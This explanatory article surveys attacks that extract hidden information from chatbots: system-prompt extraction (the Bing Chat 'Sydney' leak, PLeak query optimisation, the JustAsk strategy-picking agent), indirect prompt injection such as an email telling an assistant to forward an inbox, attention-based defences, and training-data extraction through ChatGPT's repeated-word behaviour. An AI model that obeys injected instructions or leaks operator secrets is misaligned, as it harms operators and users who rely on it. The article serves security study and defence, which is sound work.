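# Attacks that extract hidden information from chatbots, and why researchers carry them out

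## What a chatbot keeps hidden, and what counts as an attack

An extraction attack on a chatbot is an attempt to recover hidden information by querying the system and studying its responses. Chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), programs trained on text that produce answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A company that offers a chatbot to the public usually gives the model material that users do not see, such as instructions, customer records and internal documents. The model can also reproduce some of its training text, and its developer may treat its parameters, the numbers produced by training, as a trade secret.

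Researchers attack chatbots to learn what an outsider can get out of them and what resources that takes. Much of their vocabulary comes from older work in computer security. Most of the terms below closely follow the taxonomy of such attacks in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

### One request to a shop's chatbot

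An imaginary online shop sells kitchen appliances and runs its customer-service chatbot on a model rented from an AI company. A customer who has been chatting for a minute or two writes that a coffee grinder bought five weeks ago has stopped working, and asks for a refund. That message is a small part of what the model receives. The shop's software first assembles a prompt, which is the text sent to the model for one answer, and puts the customer's message at the end.

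| Part of the prompt | What it holds here | Who wrote it | Does the customer see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Keep to the shop's own products; grant refunds up to €40 without asking staff; do not mention the limit | The shop | No |
| Stored memory | Notes from an earlier visit: the customer's town, two past complaints | The shop's software | Not in the chat window |
| Retrieved documents | The returns policy, a staff note about a faulty batch of motors, a product review | The shop, its staff, a stranger | Not in the chat window, though the policy and the review are public |
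| Earlier turns | A greeting, the order number, the replies so far | The customer and the model | Yes |
| New message | The grinder has stopped working; a request for a refund | The customer | Yes |

The system prompt contains instructions from the operator, which here is the shop. It comes before the user's message and usually isn't shown to the user. The software found the documents by running a search based on the customer's question, an arrangement called retrieval-augmented generation.

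OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, describes much the same division. Users typically see their own messages, the replies and sometimes messages to and from tools, and they may not know that any others exist. OpenAI may also insert instructions that the shop never sees. OpenAI uses "system message" only for its own text and calls the operator's text the "developer message". Most people mean the developer message when they say "system prompt".

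Part of the output is hidden too. Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI sometimes shows users a summary of this reasoning but withholds the full text, partly because it may contain content that breaks the company's rules and partly for competitive reasons. If the shop's model calls a tool to look up the order, the software adds the result to the conversation and runs the model again, so the hidden part grows as the chat goes on. The user can also see text that the model no longer has, because the software cuts a ChatGPT conversation when it grows too long, and the user may not know which parts remain.

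### One stream of tokens and a learned ranking

The model receives the rows of the table as a single sequence. In OpenAI's *harmony response format*, the layout for the company's downloadable gpt-oss models, every message opens with a reserved token, number 200006, followed by the name of the role, such as "developer" or "user". Token 200008 marks the end of this header and the start of the content, and token 200007 closes the message. The operator's instructions, the customer's question, the model's own reasoning and the output of tools all go into the same string, with these markers between them.

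*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) states the consequence formally. The prompt is x = s‖u, where s is the trusted text from the operator, u is the untrusted text, and ‖ means "followed by". A function E, the embedding, turns each token into a list of d numbers. The model f then turns the sequence E(x) into probabilities for its next action, such as writing a particular token or calling a tool. Because the same E applies to s and u, the word "refund" enters the model as the same list of numbers whether it comes from the shop's instructions or a stranger's review, and nothing attached to that list records who wrote it.

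Database software once had a similar flaw. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form field and the program runs it. Programmers dealt with this by having programs stop treating user input as commands. Vassilev and colleagues make this comparison and trace many weaknesses of LLM applications to the lack of separate channels for instructions and data.

Chatbots instead learn a ranking of instructions during training. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI proposed this ranking in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) and trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on two kinds of example. When the instructions were compatible, they split a request, such as one for a twenty-line poem in Spanish, across different levels of the ranking and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. A model that never followed lower-ranking text would be safer but nearly useless,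 since it would ignore even a customer's request for a reply in Spanish. When the instructions conflicted, the researchers trained the model to answer as if the lower-ranking text were absent, or to refuse if it could not proceed. The model became more resistant even to kinds of attack that the training examples left out, but it also began to refuse or ignore some harmless requests.

OpenAI currently ranks its own rules first, then operators' instructions, then users'. Tool output and quoted text have no authority unless someone higher in the ranking grants it, as the shop does if its system prompt tells the model to apply the returns policy. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) uses a similar order (system, user, conversation history, tool output) but adds that whether a message is an instruction or data depends on context, so the model has to work it out each time. For example, a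 returns policy that tells buyers to enclose a form is written in the imperative, but it doesn't tell the model to do anything.

Training does not always succeed. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that the intended behaviour is partly a target, and that training can never cover every situation and may teach something other than what the trainers meant. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes models internally giving more weight to a user's request than to the system instruction that should override it.

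To find the reason, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, built simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity and estimate which role the model assigns to each token. They trained the classifiers on identical web text wrapped in each of five role markers in turn, to stop them from learning how users or models tend to write. They then ran the classifiers on a short conversation about gardening. The passages of model reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with the correct markers, 83% with all markers removed, and 85% with the entire conversation marked as user text, so a passage's style affected the scores far more than its label did. This test used one conversation and one small open model, but Ye and colleagues found the same pattern in other models when they labelled user-style text as tool output. The method needs access to a model's internals,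 so outsiders cannot repeat it on closed commercial models.

A different architecture might help. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes rotating the list of numbers that represents each data token, so that a word in a retrieved document is represented differently from the same word in an instruction. This design would still depend on the surrounding software to label each passage correctly.

### What there is to find

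A chatbot's hidden information can be in its prompt, in the model's parameters, in connected accounts, or on machines that many users share.

- The operator's instructions may contain business rules such as the €40 limit, safety rules and, through carelessness, passwords. Wallace and colleagues point out that knowing them also helps with other attacks.
- Memorised training text is material that the model can reproduce word for word, including people's email addresses and phone numbers. It lies in the parameters, so the shop did not put it there and cannot take it out.
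- Other users' prompts pass through the same service, where a shared cache can reveal through response times what somebody else has sent.
- Connected mail, files and records are available to the model because it needs them for its work. An operator may intend only a summary of a document and find that the chatbot will recite it.
- The model's parameters and architecture belong to the AI company. An attacker may be able to work out some of them from the answers alone.

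How much a leak matters depends on what the information is for. Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, illustrate this with a random string of sixteen characters. If the string has no use, leaking it shows only that the model followed a user's request instead of its instructions, but if it gives access to a customer database, credentials have been stolen.

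Refused behaviour often appears alongside these secrets, but it differs from them because there may be no stored document to recover. A model trained not to explain how to build a weapon may still be able to explain it, and its developer guards that ability. A researcher who has the original system prompt can compare the extracted text with it, but someone has to judge whether a forbidden answer is correct and complete enough to be dangerous. Vassilev and colleagues therefore separate "misuse enablement" from breaches of privacy.

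### The forms of attack

NIST calls the theft of instructions prompt extraction and defines it as an attempt to expose an LLM's system prompt, or any "other information in the context" that the user is not normally shown. The definition covers the staff note about faulty motors as well as the refund limit. It describes the attacker's goal, which can be reached in several ways.

One kind of attack is prompt injection, text that makes a model follow an attacker's instruction instead of its operator's or user's. In direct injection, the attacker types the text into the chat, as when a customer tries to persuade a shop's chatbot to ignore its refund limit. In indirect injection, the attacker plants the text in material the model reads, so the victim can be a user who has done nothing unusual. Wallace and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an email assistant to read the latest message.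 The message contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox, and the model follows it.

A jailbreak is input that gets a model to produce what it was trained to refuse. Researchers disagree about how jailbreaks relate to prompt injection. Serpa and colleagues treat jailbreaks as a subset of injection, while Wallace and colleagues observe that a jailbreak often contradicts no earlier instruction. The clearest way to distinguish the two is by what the input overrides. An injection overrides the operator's or user's instructions, a jailbreak overrides the safety training, and a single input can do both.

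A side channel is a signal, such as response time or a billing count, that reveals information the answer does not state. Attackers were using side channels long before chatbots existed, inferring cryptographic keys from how long a program ran or how much power it drew.

An attacker using these methods is in one of three positions. An attacker who chats with the model needs only what NIST calls query access, the ability to send inputs and receive outputs. One who plants text needs control of a web page, email or document that the model will later read, and may never open the chat. One who measures the service can send ordinary requests and record times, sizes or counts. The model doesn't have to disobey anyone for measurement to work, so training it to rank instructions better does not prevent this kind of attack.

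Most attackers of commercial chatbots have black-box access, which lets them send inputs and see outputs but not the model's internals. White-box access would also give them the model's parameters. Some black-box services also let customers adjust the randomness of the output, raise or lower the chance of specific tokens, or see the probabilities the model assigned to candidate tokens, which may let an attacker learn more from each query.

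Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, usually with permission, and it can involve the same techniques a thief would use.

### Writing a threat model

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Without one, a report that a chatbot "leaked" is hard to evaluate. The appliance shop's threat model might read as follows:

| Part | Entry for the shop |
|---|---|
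| Goal | Learn the largest refund the chatbot will grant without asking staff |
| Knowledge | The shop uses a chatbot; the attacker does not know which model it runs on or how the instructions are worded |
| Access | The public chat window, black-box, with no token probabilities |
| Budget | One customer account, 200 messages, one evening |
| Victim | The shop, which loses money if buyers learn to claim exactly €40 |

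Changing one entry can turn this into a different problem. If the attacker posts product reviews instead of chatting, the victims may be other customers, because their order details are in the prompt when the model reads the review. If the message budget rises to a million, the shop might notice the traffic.

The threat model must also define what counts as success. In the study by Serpa and colleagues, the attacker was a chat user who could change language and adapt to refusals. An attack succeeded only if the exact secret string appeared in a reply. That rule is unambiguous, but it misses partial, encoded and paraphrased leaks. It would be too strict for the shop, where "forty euros" or a broad hint would help the attacker as much as the figure itself. Since a model can invent a plausible number, the attacker would still have to check it, perhaps by claiming €40 on one order and €41 on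 another.

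## The hidden instructions of Bing Chat and later applications

In February 2023 Microsoft opened Bing Chat, a search assistant built on an OpenAI model, to a limited group of users. Within days Kevin Liu, a student at Stanford University, had extracted its system prompt. He told the model to ignore its earlier instructions and report what came before the conversation, then asked for the rest piece by piece. The prompt was a list of rules in plain English that gave the assistant the code name "Sydney", told it not to disclose that name, and described how it should answer. Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, got a matching list by posing as an OpenAI developer.

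Liu's first wording soon stopped working, and Liu found another. Microsoft confirmed to The Verge, a technology news site, that the rules were genuine and said it was still adjusting them. Both students needed only access to the chat window and a few messages.

### Telling a real prompt from an invented one

Companies rarely confirm a leak like this, and a model asked for its instructions can invent plausible ones, so an attacker has to judge whether the list of rules it gives is real. The two students' lists matched. *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito, 2023) describes a method based on this kind of agreement for telling true extractions from invented ones.

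They placed known prompts behind 11 language models and sent up to 105 queries at each prompt. Five of the queries were their own and GPT-4 wrote the other hundred as variations. The service kept no memory from one query to the next. A second, much smaller model then compared the replies. The researchers had trained it on 16,000 extraction attempts for which they knew the right answer, and its task was to estimate how much of the real prompt a reply contained, given what the other replies looked like:

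P(eᵢ) = E_π [ f(eᵢ | π(e_{j≠i})) ]

Here eᵢ is one reply, e_{j≠i} are the others, and f is the small model's estimate. E_π averages over orderings π of the other replies, so their order does not affect the result. The attacker takes the reply with the highest P as the final guess and uses P as a measure of confidence.

Zhang and colleagues counted a guess as correct if it contained at least 90% of the prompt's tokens in the right order. Averaged over three collections of prompts, the share recovered ranged from 68% for Alpaca-7B to 95% for Llama-2-chat-70B. When P passed 90%, the guess was right more than 90% of the time for every model they compared except Alpaca-7B, where it was right about 80% of the time. These services had no defences, and all of them had a hidden prompt, so the precision figures do not cover models without one.

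The researchers also tried an obvious defence, a filter that returned an empty reply whenever five consecutive words or word-parts of the output matched the prompt. It cut the attack's success rate to zero for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They then asked three other models to disguise the text by putting a symbol between the words or using a simple cipher. Alpaca-7B could not follow such a request, so the filter still worked, but the larger Llama-2-chat-70B could, and it leaked 68% to 80% of the prompts, depending on the collection.

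Zhang and colleagues used a similar disguise on Bing Chat itself. A request in English failed, probably because Microsoft was filtering the output, so they asked for the instructions in other languages. The Japanese and Finnish replies, translated back into English, agreed with each other and were more than 800 tokens long. One rule required the assistant to refuse to discuss its rules. Microsoft had published no official text for comparison, so the agreement between the replies is the only evidence that the extraction was accurate.

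### Letting a program write the query

The queries in these attacks were sentences that a person might write. Hui, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *PLeak*, had a program search for the query instead. The program cannot see the target's prompt, so it practises on stand-ins: a few sample system prompts, and a downloadable model whose internals the attacker can inspect. It looks for a short string of tokens, a, that makes this model likely to repeat whichever sample prompt comes before it. In mathematical terms, the program minimises

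L(a) = − Σ_{e∈D} (1/nₑ) Σᵢ log Pr(eᵢ | e ‖ a, e₁, …, eᵢ₋₁)

D is the set of sample prompts, nₑ is the number of tokens in sample e, and ‖ again means "followed by". Each probability is the model's chance of writing the next token of the prompt correctly after it has written the earlier ones.

Every position in the string can hold any token in the model's vocabulary, so the program can't try all the combinations, and a search for the whole prompt at once tends to get stuck. Hui and colleagues' program therefore starts by looking for a string that makes the model repeat only the opening tokens of each sample. Whenever the loss stops falling, the program lengthens the target by a fixed number of tokens, until the target is the complete prompt. The opening matters most because a model that has begun to repeat a text is likely to continue. For each target length, the program uses gradients to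 estimate which single-token replacements would lower the loss, then tests the best candidates.

The attacker develops the strings gradually, but each finished string is a request for the entire prompt in one reply. The attacker sends several of them and keeps the text that the replies have in common. The strings can be short. In one test, lengthening them from 8 tokens to 10 raised the share of exact recoveries from 43% to 90%. Strings that the researchers developed on LLaMA-2 also worked on three other models, recovering at least 90% of one collection of prompts from each.

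Hui and colleagues tried the method on 50 applications on Poe, a site run by Quora that hosts chatbots made by its users. They recovered the exact prompt from 68% of them, compared with 20% using handwritten queries and 18% using methods adapted from jailbreaking. When they added a filter that deleted the prompt's sentences from the replies, the method's success rate fell to 30% and the other rates fell to zero. They had chosen applications whose developers published their prompts, so they could check every result without taking secret prompts. These developers have little reason to build defences, so the success rate may be lower for applications whose prompts are secret. They say the method worked equally well on a private application of their own, but that is a single case. They told Poe about the problem in December 2023 and had not received an answer when they released the paper.

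### What 1,200 applications gave away

Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, tested a much wider range of products. They picked 200 applications from each of six platforms: OpenAI's GPT Store, Poe, ByteDance's Coze, Alibaba's Tongyi Agent Platform, Baidu's AgentBuilder and Tencent's Yuanqi. The applications varied in popularity, function and category. The researchers collected existing attack queries that security enthusiasts had posted online and sent each one to each application ten times.

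The researchers verified leaks in two ways. If they could reach the developer, they asked whether the text was the real system prompt. Otherwise, at least seven of the ten replies to the same query had to have the same meaning, and two researchers, working separately, then had to agree that the text was a leak. The second method is weaker because a model can give the same made-up prompt ten times. But these were finished applications built around system prompts, so a real prompt did exist.

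The results label the six platforms only as A to F. Across all of them, 1,064 of the 1,200 applications leaked (89%), ranging from 162 of 200 on the most resistant platform (81.0%) to 187 of 200 on the least resistant (93.5%). Ogundoyin and colleagues (2025), cited by Serpa and colleagues, found a similar rate in a survey of one company's products, where 92.2% of 14,904 custom versions of ChatGPT were vulnerable to prompt extraction.

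Every leaked prompt revealed how the application worked, and some also contained more sensitive material. The researchers report these cases as percentages of the leaking applications, and the last column below gives approximate counts.

| What the leaked prompt also contained | Share of the 1,064 leaking applications | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Details of workflows and tools | 5.1% | 54 |
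| Content from private documents | 4.7% | 50 |
| The developer's name, email, phone number or home address | 2.9% | 31 |
| Access secrets | 1.6% | 17 |
| Internal rules against jailbreaks and injection | 0.8% | 9 |

The 1.6% figure for access secrets covers only the applications that leaked, so it amounts to about 17 applications, or one in seventy of the 1,200 tested. Access secrets include private network addresses and system identifiers as well as API keys, the passwords that one program uses to call another, so fewer than 17 may have exposed a working key. A popular travel planner did expose one. Its developer had put the key for Amap, a Chinese mapping service, in the system prompt so that the model could plan routes, and anyone who extracted the prompt could have used the service at the developer's expense.

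About 52% of the leaking applications, or roughly 553, had instructions forbidding disclosure. This share alone does not show that such instructions are useless, because Yang and colleagues do not say how many of the 136 applications that did not leak had them too. But even if all 136 did, 553 of the 689 applications with a prohibition would have leaked, so the failure rate was at least about 80%.

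All six companies acknowledged the reports. Alibaba and Baidu rated the problem a medium-severity vulnerability and paid bounties, while the other four gave no rating. OpenAI explains in its public bounty policy that problems with a model's behaviour fit such programmes poorly because they are not separate bugs that can be fixed directly. The researchers also wrote to 368 developers. Many who replied were surprised that users could get at the prompt, and some removed personal details or cancelled exposed keys, as the travel planner's developer did. When the paper appeared, the platforms had not yet told the researchers of any fixes.

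### One success for each model

An application can leak hidden information because its developer was careless or because the underlying model is easy to persuade. To test the models alone, Serpa and colleagues gave them all the same system prompt, which contained a random code and an order to protect it. Their audit, NEVAN, covered the 363 models listed on 6 October 2026 by OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models. An AI agent carried out the attacks, guided by a human researcher. The test software hid the code from the agent and reported only whether each attempt had succeeded.

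The agent got the code from 296 of the 363 models. Another 17 could not be reached by text, for example because they produced only audio, and 50 answered without revealing the code. The "eight in ten" in the paper's title refers to 296 out of 363. Leaving out the unreachable models raises the share to 86%.

Neither figure measures how often a model leaks when attacked, because a model counted as captured after one success and then left the queue, however many attempts had failed before. If a model leaks the code in one attempt out of twenty, the chance of at least one success in fifty independent attempts is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. That model would very probably appear in the results beside one that leaks every time. An operator assessing the risk would want to distinguish between the two.

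The queue also distorts the comparison between methods. A request to translate the instructions into French worked on 116 models, more than any other method, but the agent tried it first, on every model. It tried later methods only on the models where the earlier ones had failed. Serpa and colleagues therefore warn against concluding that French is especially effective.

The 50 models that did not reveal the full code include many of the newest from OpenAI and Anthropic, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. In the last stage of the campaign, some 2,700 conversations produced only one more capture. This suggests that the remaining models are harder to attack, but it does not show that they are safe. A method that works once in a hundred attempts has a 60% chance of failing fifty times in a row, and methods that nobody tried might work. One of Xiaomi's MiMo models revealed part of the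 code, which did not count under the exact-match rule.

### An agent that chooses its own strategy

In NEVAN, a person helped the agent when it got stuck. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask*, built a system called JustAsk that instead chooses its next move by a rule. The researchers wrote its 28 strategies in advance. Half take a single message, such as claiming authority or asking the model to reflect on its own guidelines. The other half take several messages, such as starting with a harmless question and asking for a little more each time. The researchers call the system "self-evolving", but the strategies stay fixed and only the agent's estimate of which ones work on a given target changes.

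The rule comes from the mathematics of gambling machines with unknown odds. A gambler wants to play the machine that has paid best so far, but also has to try the others in case one of them is better. JustAsk gives each strategy s a score called an upper confidence bound and uses the strategy with the highest:

UCB(s) = r̄ₛ + c √(ln N / nₛ)

The first term, r̄ₛ, is the strategy's success rate so far. N is the total number of attempts, nₛ is the number that used this strategy, and c sets the weight of exploration relative to past success. The researchers set c to √2. Suppose that after ten attempts, one strategy has worked four times out of eight and another has failed twice. The first scores 0.5 + 0.76 = 1.26 and the second scores 0 + 1.52 = 1.52, so the agent tries the second again. If the second keeps failing, its exploration bonus shrinks and the agent goes back to the first.

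Zheng and colleagues ran JustAsk on 41 commercial models through OpenRouter, with up to 20 attempts per model, and report success on all of them. The rule for choosing strategies made little difference in most cases, since 33 of the 41 models gave an answer that counted as success when the agent simply asked them to describe themselves. It helped more on harder targets. In a test on Claude Sonnet 4 with a known prompt, five attempts using the rule did as well as ten with strategies picked at random.

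The claim of complete success depends on how the researchers measured success. They had no official text for most of the 41 models, so they checked whether the extracted texts agreed with each other, as Zhang and colleagues had. A program turned each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how similar the lists were. One score compared two answers to the same strategy, another compared answers to different strategies, and an average of 0.7 or more counted as success. With a higher threshold, fewer models would have passed: 90% at 0.75, 73% at 0.80 and 46% at 0.85.

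A more serious problem is that some of the models may have had no hidden prompt. Customers who use a model through an API, an interface for other programs, normally supply the system prompt themselves, and the provider may or may not add its own text. A model with no prompt can still answer a question about its guidelines, because it learned in training how assistants describe themselves. It will probably say each time that it tries to be helpful, honest and safe, so its answers will agree.

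Several of the paper's own findings suggest this. Only one model, xAI's Grok, produced what looked like the actual wording of a prompt. The researchers class 68% of the extractions as "weak", meaning a basic identity and generic guidelines. Eleven of the 41 models gave the wrong developer, and Baidu's ERNIE gave "OpenCore AI", which Baidu is unlikely to have written in its instructions. The researchers attribute these errors to training data that contained other models' output. If they are right, at least this part of the answers came from training rather than a prompt. StepFun's Step3 gave its developer as DeepSeek, OpenAI or StepFun, depending on the strategy, but it still scored 0.77 and counted as a success.

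The researchers checked some extractions against real prompts. xAI has published Grok's system prompt, and the extracted version scored 0.89 for similarity, where 1 would mean identical in meaning. For Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, they compared one component's extracted instructions with text that others had recovered from the program's files, and the score was 0.94. The scores for two command-line programs with public source code were 0.87 for Google's Gemini CLI and 0.67 for OpenAI's Codex CLI. These scores are good evidence that JustAsk can recover the substance of a prompt when there is one.

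Two further checks are less convincing. Agreement and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94 across extractions with a known answer, but a prompt existed in all of these cases. In a controlled test, the researchers wrote system prompts for four leading models and then tried to extract them. They had based these prompts on the same models' self-descriptions from the earlier experiment, so a model that gave its usual self-description instead of its prompt would still have scored well.

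A better test would be to run a downloadable model with an empty system prompt and see whether its answers pass the 0.7 threshold. Zheng and colleagues do not report such a control. They acknowledge that the score measures agreement, not accuracy, when the true text is unknown. Their result on the 41 models shows that the models describe themselves consistently, but it does not establish how many had a secret prompt.

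### Why written prohibitions fail

In the same controlled test, adding one sentence that asked the model not to share its configuration lowered the average similarity between the extracted and real prompts from 0.72 to 0.68, though the similarity rose slightly for Claude Opus 4.5. A 2,500-character warning that listed the known tricks lowered the average to 0.59. The test's circular design makes these numbers rough, but they are consistent with the fact that some applications leaked despite an explicit ban.

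Part of the reason is that models learn to rank instructions imperfectly. Yang and colleagues looked for a more specific cause in attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. At each position, the model computes a list of numbers q, which represents the information relevant at that position. It compares q with a list kᵢ for every earlier token i to get a score, q·kᵢ/√d, where d is the number of entries in each list. The softmax function then turns the scores into attention weights by raising e to the power of each score and rescaling the results to add up to 1.

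The researchers took three small open models and combined 10 system prompts, 100 prohibitions and 200 attack queries, which makes 200,000 cases for each model. In every case they measured how the model's attention was divided between the prohibition and the attack:

DAR = A_def / (A_def + A_adv)

A_def is the average attention from the model's output to the tokens of the prohibition, and A_adv is the average attention to the tokens of the attack. The ratio tended to be lower when the attack succeeded. The difference was already present at the first token of the reply, before the model had recited anything. Yang and colleagues call this shift towards the attacker's text "attention drift".

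They then traced where it arises. The model's internal representations of the two texts hardly differed in strength, and the lists kᵢ differed only a little. The scores differed clearly, because the attack is a request the model is about to answer, and its tokens match what the model needs to produce that answer. In Mistral-7B, 8.7% of the attack's tokens had a score of zero or above, against 5.8% of the prohibition's, and the attack's positive scores were somewhat higher on average. Softmax enlarged these small advantages because it is exponential.

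This account explains why a clear prohibition can still have little influence, but the evidence for it is mostly correlational. A model about to comply with a request would probably attend to that request, whatever caused it to comply. The measurements also come from models with seven or eight billion parameters, much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

### What protection costs

Yang and colleagues built a defence called AREA on this idea. It is meant to draw the model's attention back to the prohibition by inserting a short "soft prompt" between the prohibition and the user's message. A soft prompt is a series of number lists that go directly into the model and need not correspond to any words. A program adjusts these numbers in advance, without changing the model, to make it attend more to the prohibition at the start of its reply, give a set refusal when someone attacks, and answer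 ordinary messages much as it would without the defence.

The researchers compared AREA with other defences on 50 system prompts from public collections. Another language model scored how much of the prompt each attack revealed and how useful the application remained for normal questions. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Defence | What it does | Leakage (1–10, lower is better) | Usefulness (1–10, higher is better) |
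|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition only | Tells the model not to disclose the prompt | 6.14 | 7.64 |
| PromptKeeper | Checks replies for signs of a leak and suppresses them | 5.85 | 5.57 |
| PromptObfuscation | Replaces the written prompt with a soft prompt | 1.12 | 5.34 |
| SysVec | Replaces the written prompt with numbers added inside the model | 1.11 | 4.36 |
| AREA | Keeps the written prompt and adds a soft prompt after the prohibition | 1.40 | 7.13 |

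PromptKeeper, the output filter, did badly here at both stopping leaks and keeping replies useful. On the other two models it stopped more leaks, but usefulness fell even lower. The filter relies on normal replies being statistically similar, so that a leak stands out. Replies to open-ended questions vary widely, and it misclassified many of them as leaks. A filter that only checks for matching text would make fewer such mistakes, but translation and simple ciphers defeat it, as they did in 2023.

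PromptObfuscation and SysVec replace the written instructions so that the model never receives them and can't recite them. It is difficult to make the replacement produce the same behaviour, because a program learns it from example questions and answers, which may not involve every rule. In a trial with working agents, PromptObfuscation preserved a simple persona but worsened the performance of an agent that had to follow many complicated rules.

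ProxyPrompt, by Zhuang and colleagues (2025), is a similar method. Zheng and colleagues describe it as searching for a set of numbers that preserves what the prompt does while hiding its wording. This requires access to the model's parameters and the ability to feed numbers into the model directly. A business that rents a model and sends it text, like the appliance shop, has neither, so only the AI company or a platform that runs its own models could offer this protection. ProxyPrompt may lose complicated rules as the similar methods do, but Yang and colleagues did not include it in their comparison.

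AREA has the same requirement, and it needs about nine minutes of computation on a high-end processor for every new system prompt. It also weakens under sustained attack. The researchers let an attacking program revise its queries over 90 rounds while a judge with access to the real prompt picked the queries that came closest. The replies' similarity in meaning to the prompt rose to about 0.67, mostly through paraphrase. An attacker who saw only the replies, as a real one would, made much less progress. AREA's success also only partly supports the attention account, because the training rewards the refusal directly as well as the shift in attention.

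### Valuable property or public text

These drawbacks are justified only if a secret prompt is valuable, and many developers think it is. Hui and colleagues found that 55% of 7,165 applications on Poe kept their prompts confidential, and they treat extraction as theft of intellectual property. When a small company builds a product on a rented model, the prompt may be most of what it has made, and a competitor who copies it can rent the same model. Identifying the model isn't very hard. Zhang and colleagues ran extracted prompts on six candidate models, compared the answers with those of the target, and identified the right model in 72% of 60 cases.

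The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes widely used security guidance, takes the opposite view. According to its 2025 guidance, which Serpa and colleagues quote, a system prompt "should not be considered a secret" or used as a security control, and developers should keep passwords, keys and database credentials out of it.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because information can be both valuable and impossible to hide. OWASP is plainly right about credentials. The travel planner's Amap key could have stayed in the software that called the mapping service, without being given to the model. Many business rules can be kept from the model in the same way. The appliance shop could have its model pass each refund claim to an ordinary program that checks it against the €40 limit and returns a yes or no. A patient customer might still work out the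 limit by making claims of different sizes, but could not extract it from the model, which would never have received it.

OWASP's advice helps less with the part of a prompt that makes the product good, such as carefully tested directions for planning a trip. The model needs those directions in some form, so the developer can't simply move them elsewhere. A defence like AREA might be worth its drawbacks here, since it would at least slow copying.

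It is unclear how much developers lose when their prompts are copied. Hui and colleagues and Yang and colleagues measured how closely the extracted text matched the original, but Yang and colleagues concede that this does not measure how useful the text is to an attacker. The harm from what a prompt reveals about the rest of a system is better documented. Yang and colleagues cite a reported flaw in Windsurf, a programming assistant, in which an attacker who knew the leaked prompt could misuse a poorly protected tool to send out files containing secrets. Hiding the prompt would have made that attack harder to plan but would have left the tool poorly protected.

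The hidden instructions of well-known products are largely no longer secret. Public collections on the code-sharing site GitHub hold the extracted prompts of more than 30 AI products, including the programming tools Cursor and Replit, so a competitor can read them without attacking the products. xAI publishes Grok's instructions itself.

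## Training text recovered from ChatGPT and its successors

An operator can rewrite a leaked system prompt, but memorised training text is much harder to remove because it isn't stored in a file that can be deleted. In 2023 researchers recovered thousands of memorised passages from ChatGPT, which had shown almost no memorisation in ordinary tests. Other researchers have since extracted nearly complete novels from a commercial chatbot.

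### Why a model can recite a passage

A training program shows the model text and adjusts the parameters to make each correct next token more probable. From most text the model picks up general patterns, such as grammar and common facts. For some passages, though, the probabilities of the right tokens become so high that the model can write out the whole passage. The chance that it follows a prompt p with an exact passage x of n tokens is the product of the chances of the individual tokens:

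P(x | p) = Pr(x₁ | p) × Pr(x₂ | p, x₁) × … × Pr(xₙ | p, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

A 50-token passage comes out whole about 60% of the time if each token has a probability of 99%, but only about once in a quadrillion attempts if each has a probability of 50%. A long exact match is therefore strong evidence that the model learned that particular passage, unless the text is predictable, like a list of numbers.

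According to Carlini (2025), in *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright*, a model is more likely to recite a passage from its training data if the model is larger, the passage recurs in that data, or the prompt includes more of the passage's original context.

### What counts as extracted

The ChatGPT study, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023), distinguishes two kinds of memorised text. A passage from the training data is *extractable* if an attacker without access to that data can construct a prompt that makes the model produce the passage. It is *discoverable* if the model produces it when a researcher supplies the text that precedes it in the training data.

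Earlier studies had found that many models would complete roughly 1% of their training data when given the preceding 50 or so tokens, but real attacks had recovered far less. The best-known attack, on OpenAI's GPT-2, yielded about 600 passages, or some 0.00001% of the training data. Nasr and colleagues found that the gap came mostly from the difficulty of checking whether output was memorised. The GPT-2 team had searched the web by hand for each candidate and checked only 1,800. Nasr and colleagues repeated the same kind of attack on nine open models with public training data, and looked up the output automatically in a sorted index of that data. A billion tokens of output from each model contained between several hundred thousand and several million distinct memorised sequences.

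They counted a match only if at least 50 consecutive tokens, or about 37 words, were identical. To choose this length, they compared the training data with news articles written after it was collected. Apart from direct quotations, no overlap was longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that figure to be safe. A long match doesn't always prove memorization, since a model can also copy text from the prompt. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) proposes measuring the probability the model assigns to comparable text it never trained on, and counting a passage as extracted only if its probability is clearly higher.

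OpenAI keeps ChatGPT's training data secret, so the researchers merged several public collections of web text into a nine-terabyte reference set. This set misses some of the text ChatGPT learned from. The researchers found memorised passages in 150 of 494 replies by searching the web by hand, but in only 70 by checking the reference set.

### The repeated word

Attacks on open models usually give the model a few words from the web and let it continue the text. This hardly worked on gpt-3.5-turbo, the ChatGPT model that the researchers tested. OpenAI had trained it to hold a conversation, so it replied to text fragments instead of continuing them, and it had probably also learned to refuse some requests for training data. Only 0.02% of 50 million output tokens belonged to a sequence that matched the reference set, compared with 0.85% for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related model without the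 conversational training.

In July 2023 Milad Nasr, while working on a different attack, noticed that ChatGPT behaved strangely when a prompt contained the same word several times. He and his colleagues then asked it to repeat a single word, such as "poem", without stopping. The model repeated the word several hundred times and then began producing other text. Much of this text was nonsense, but some of it was training data. The researchers realised this almost three weeks later, when they compared the output with a public dataset.

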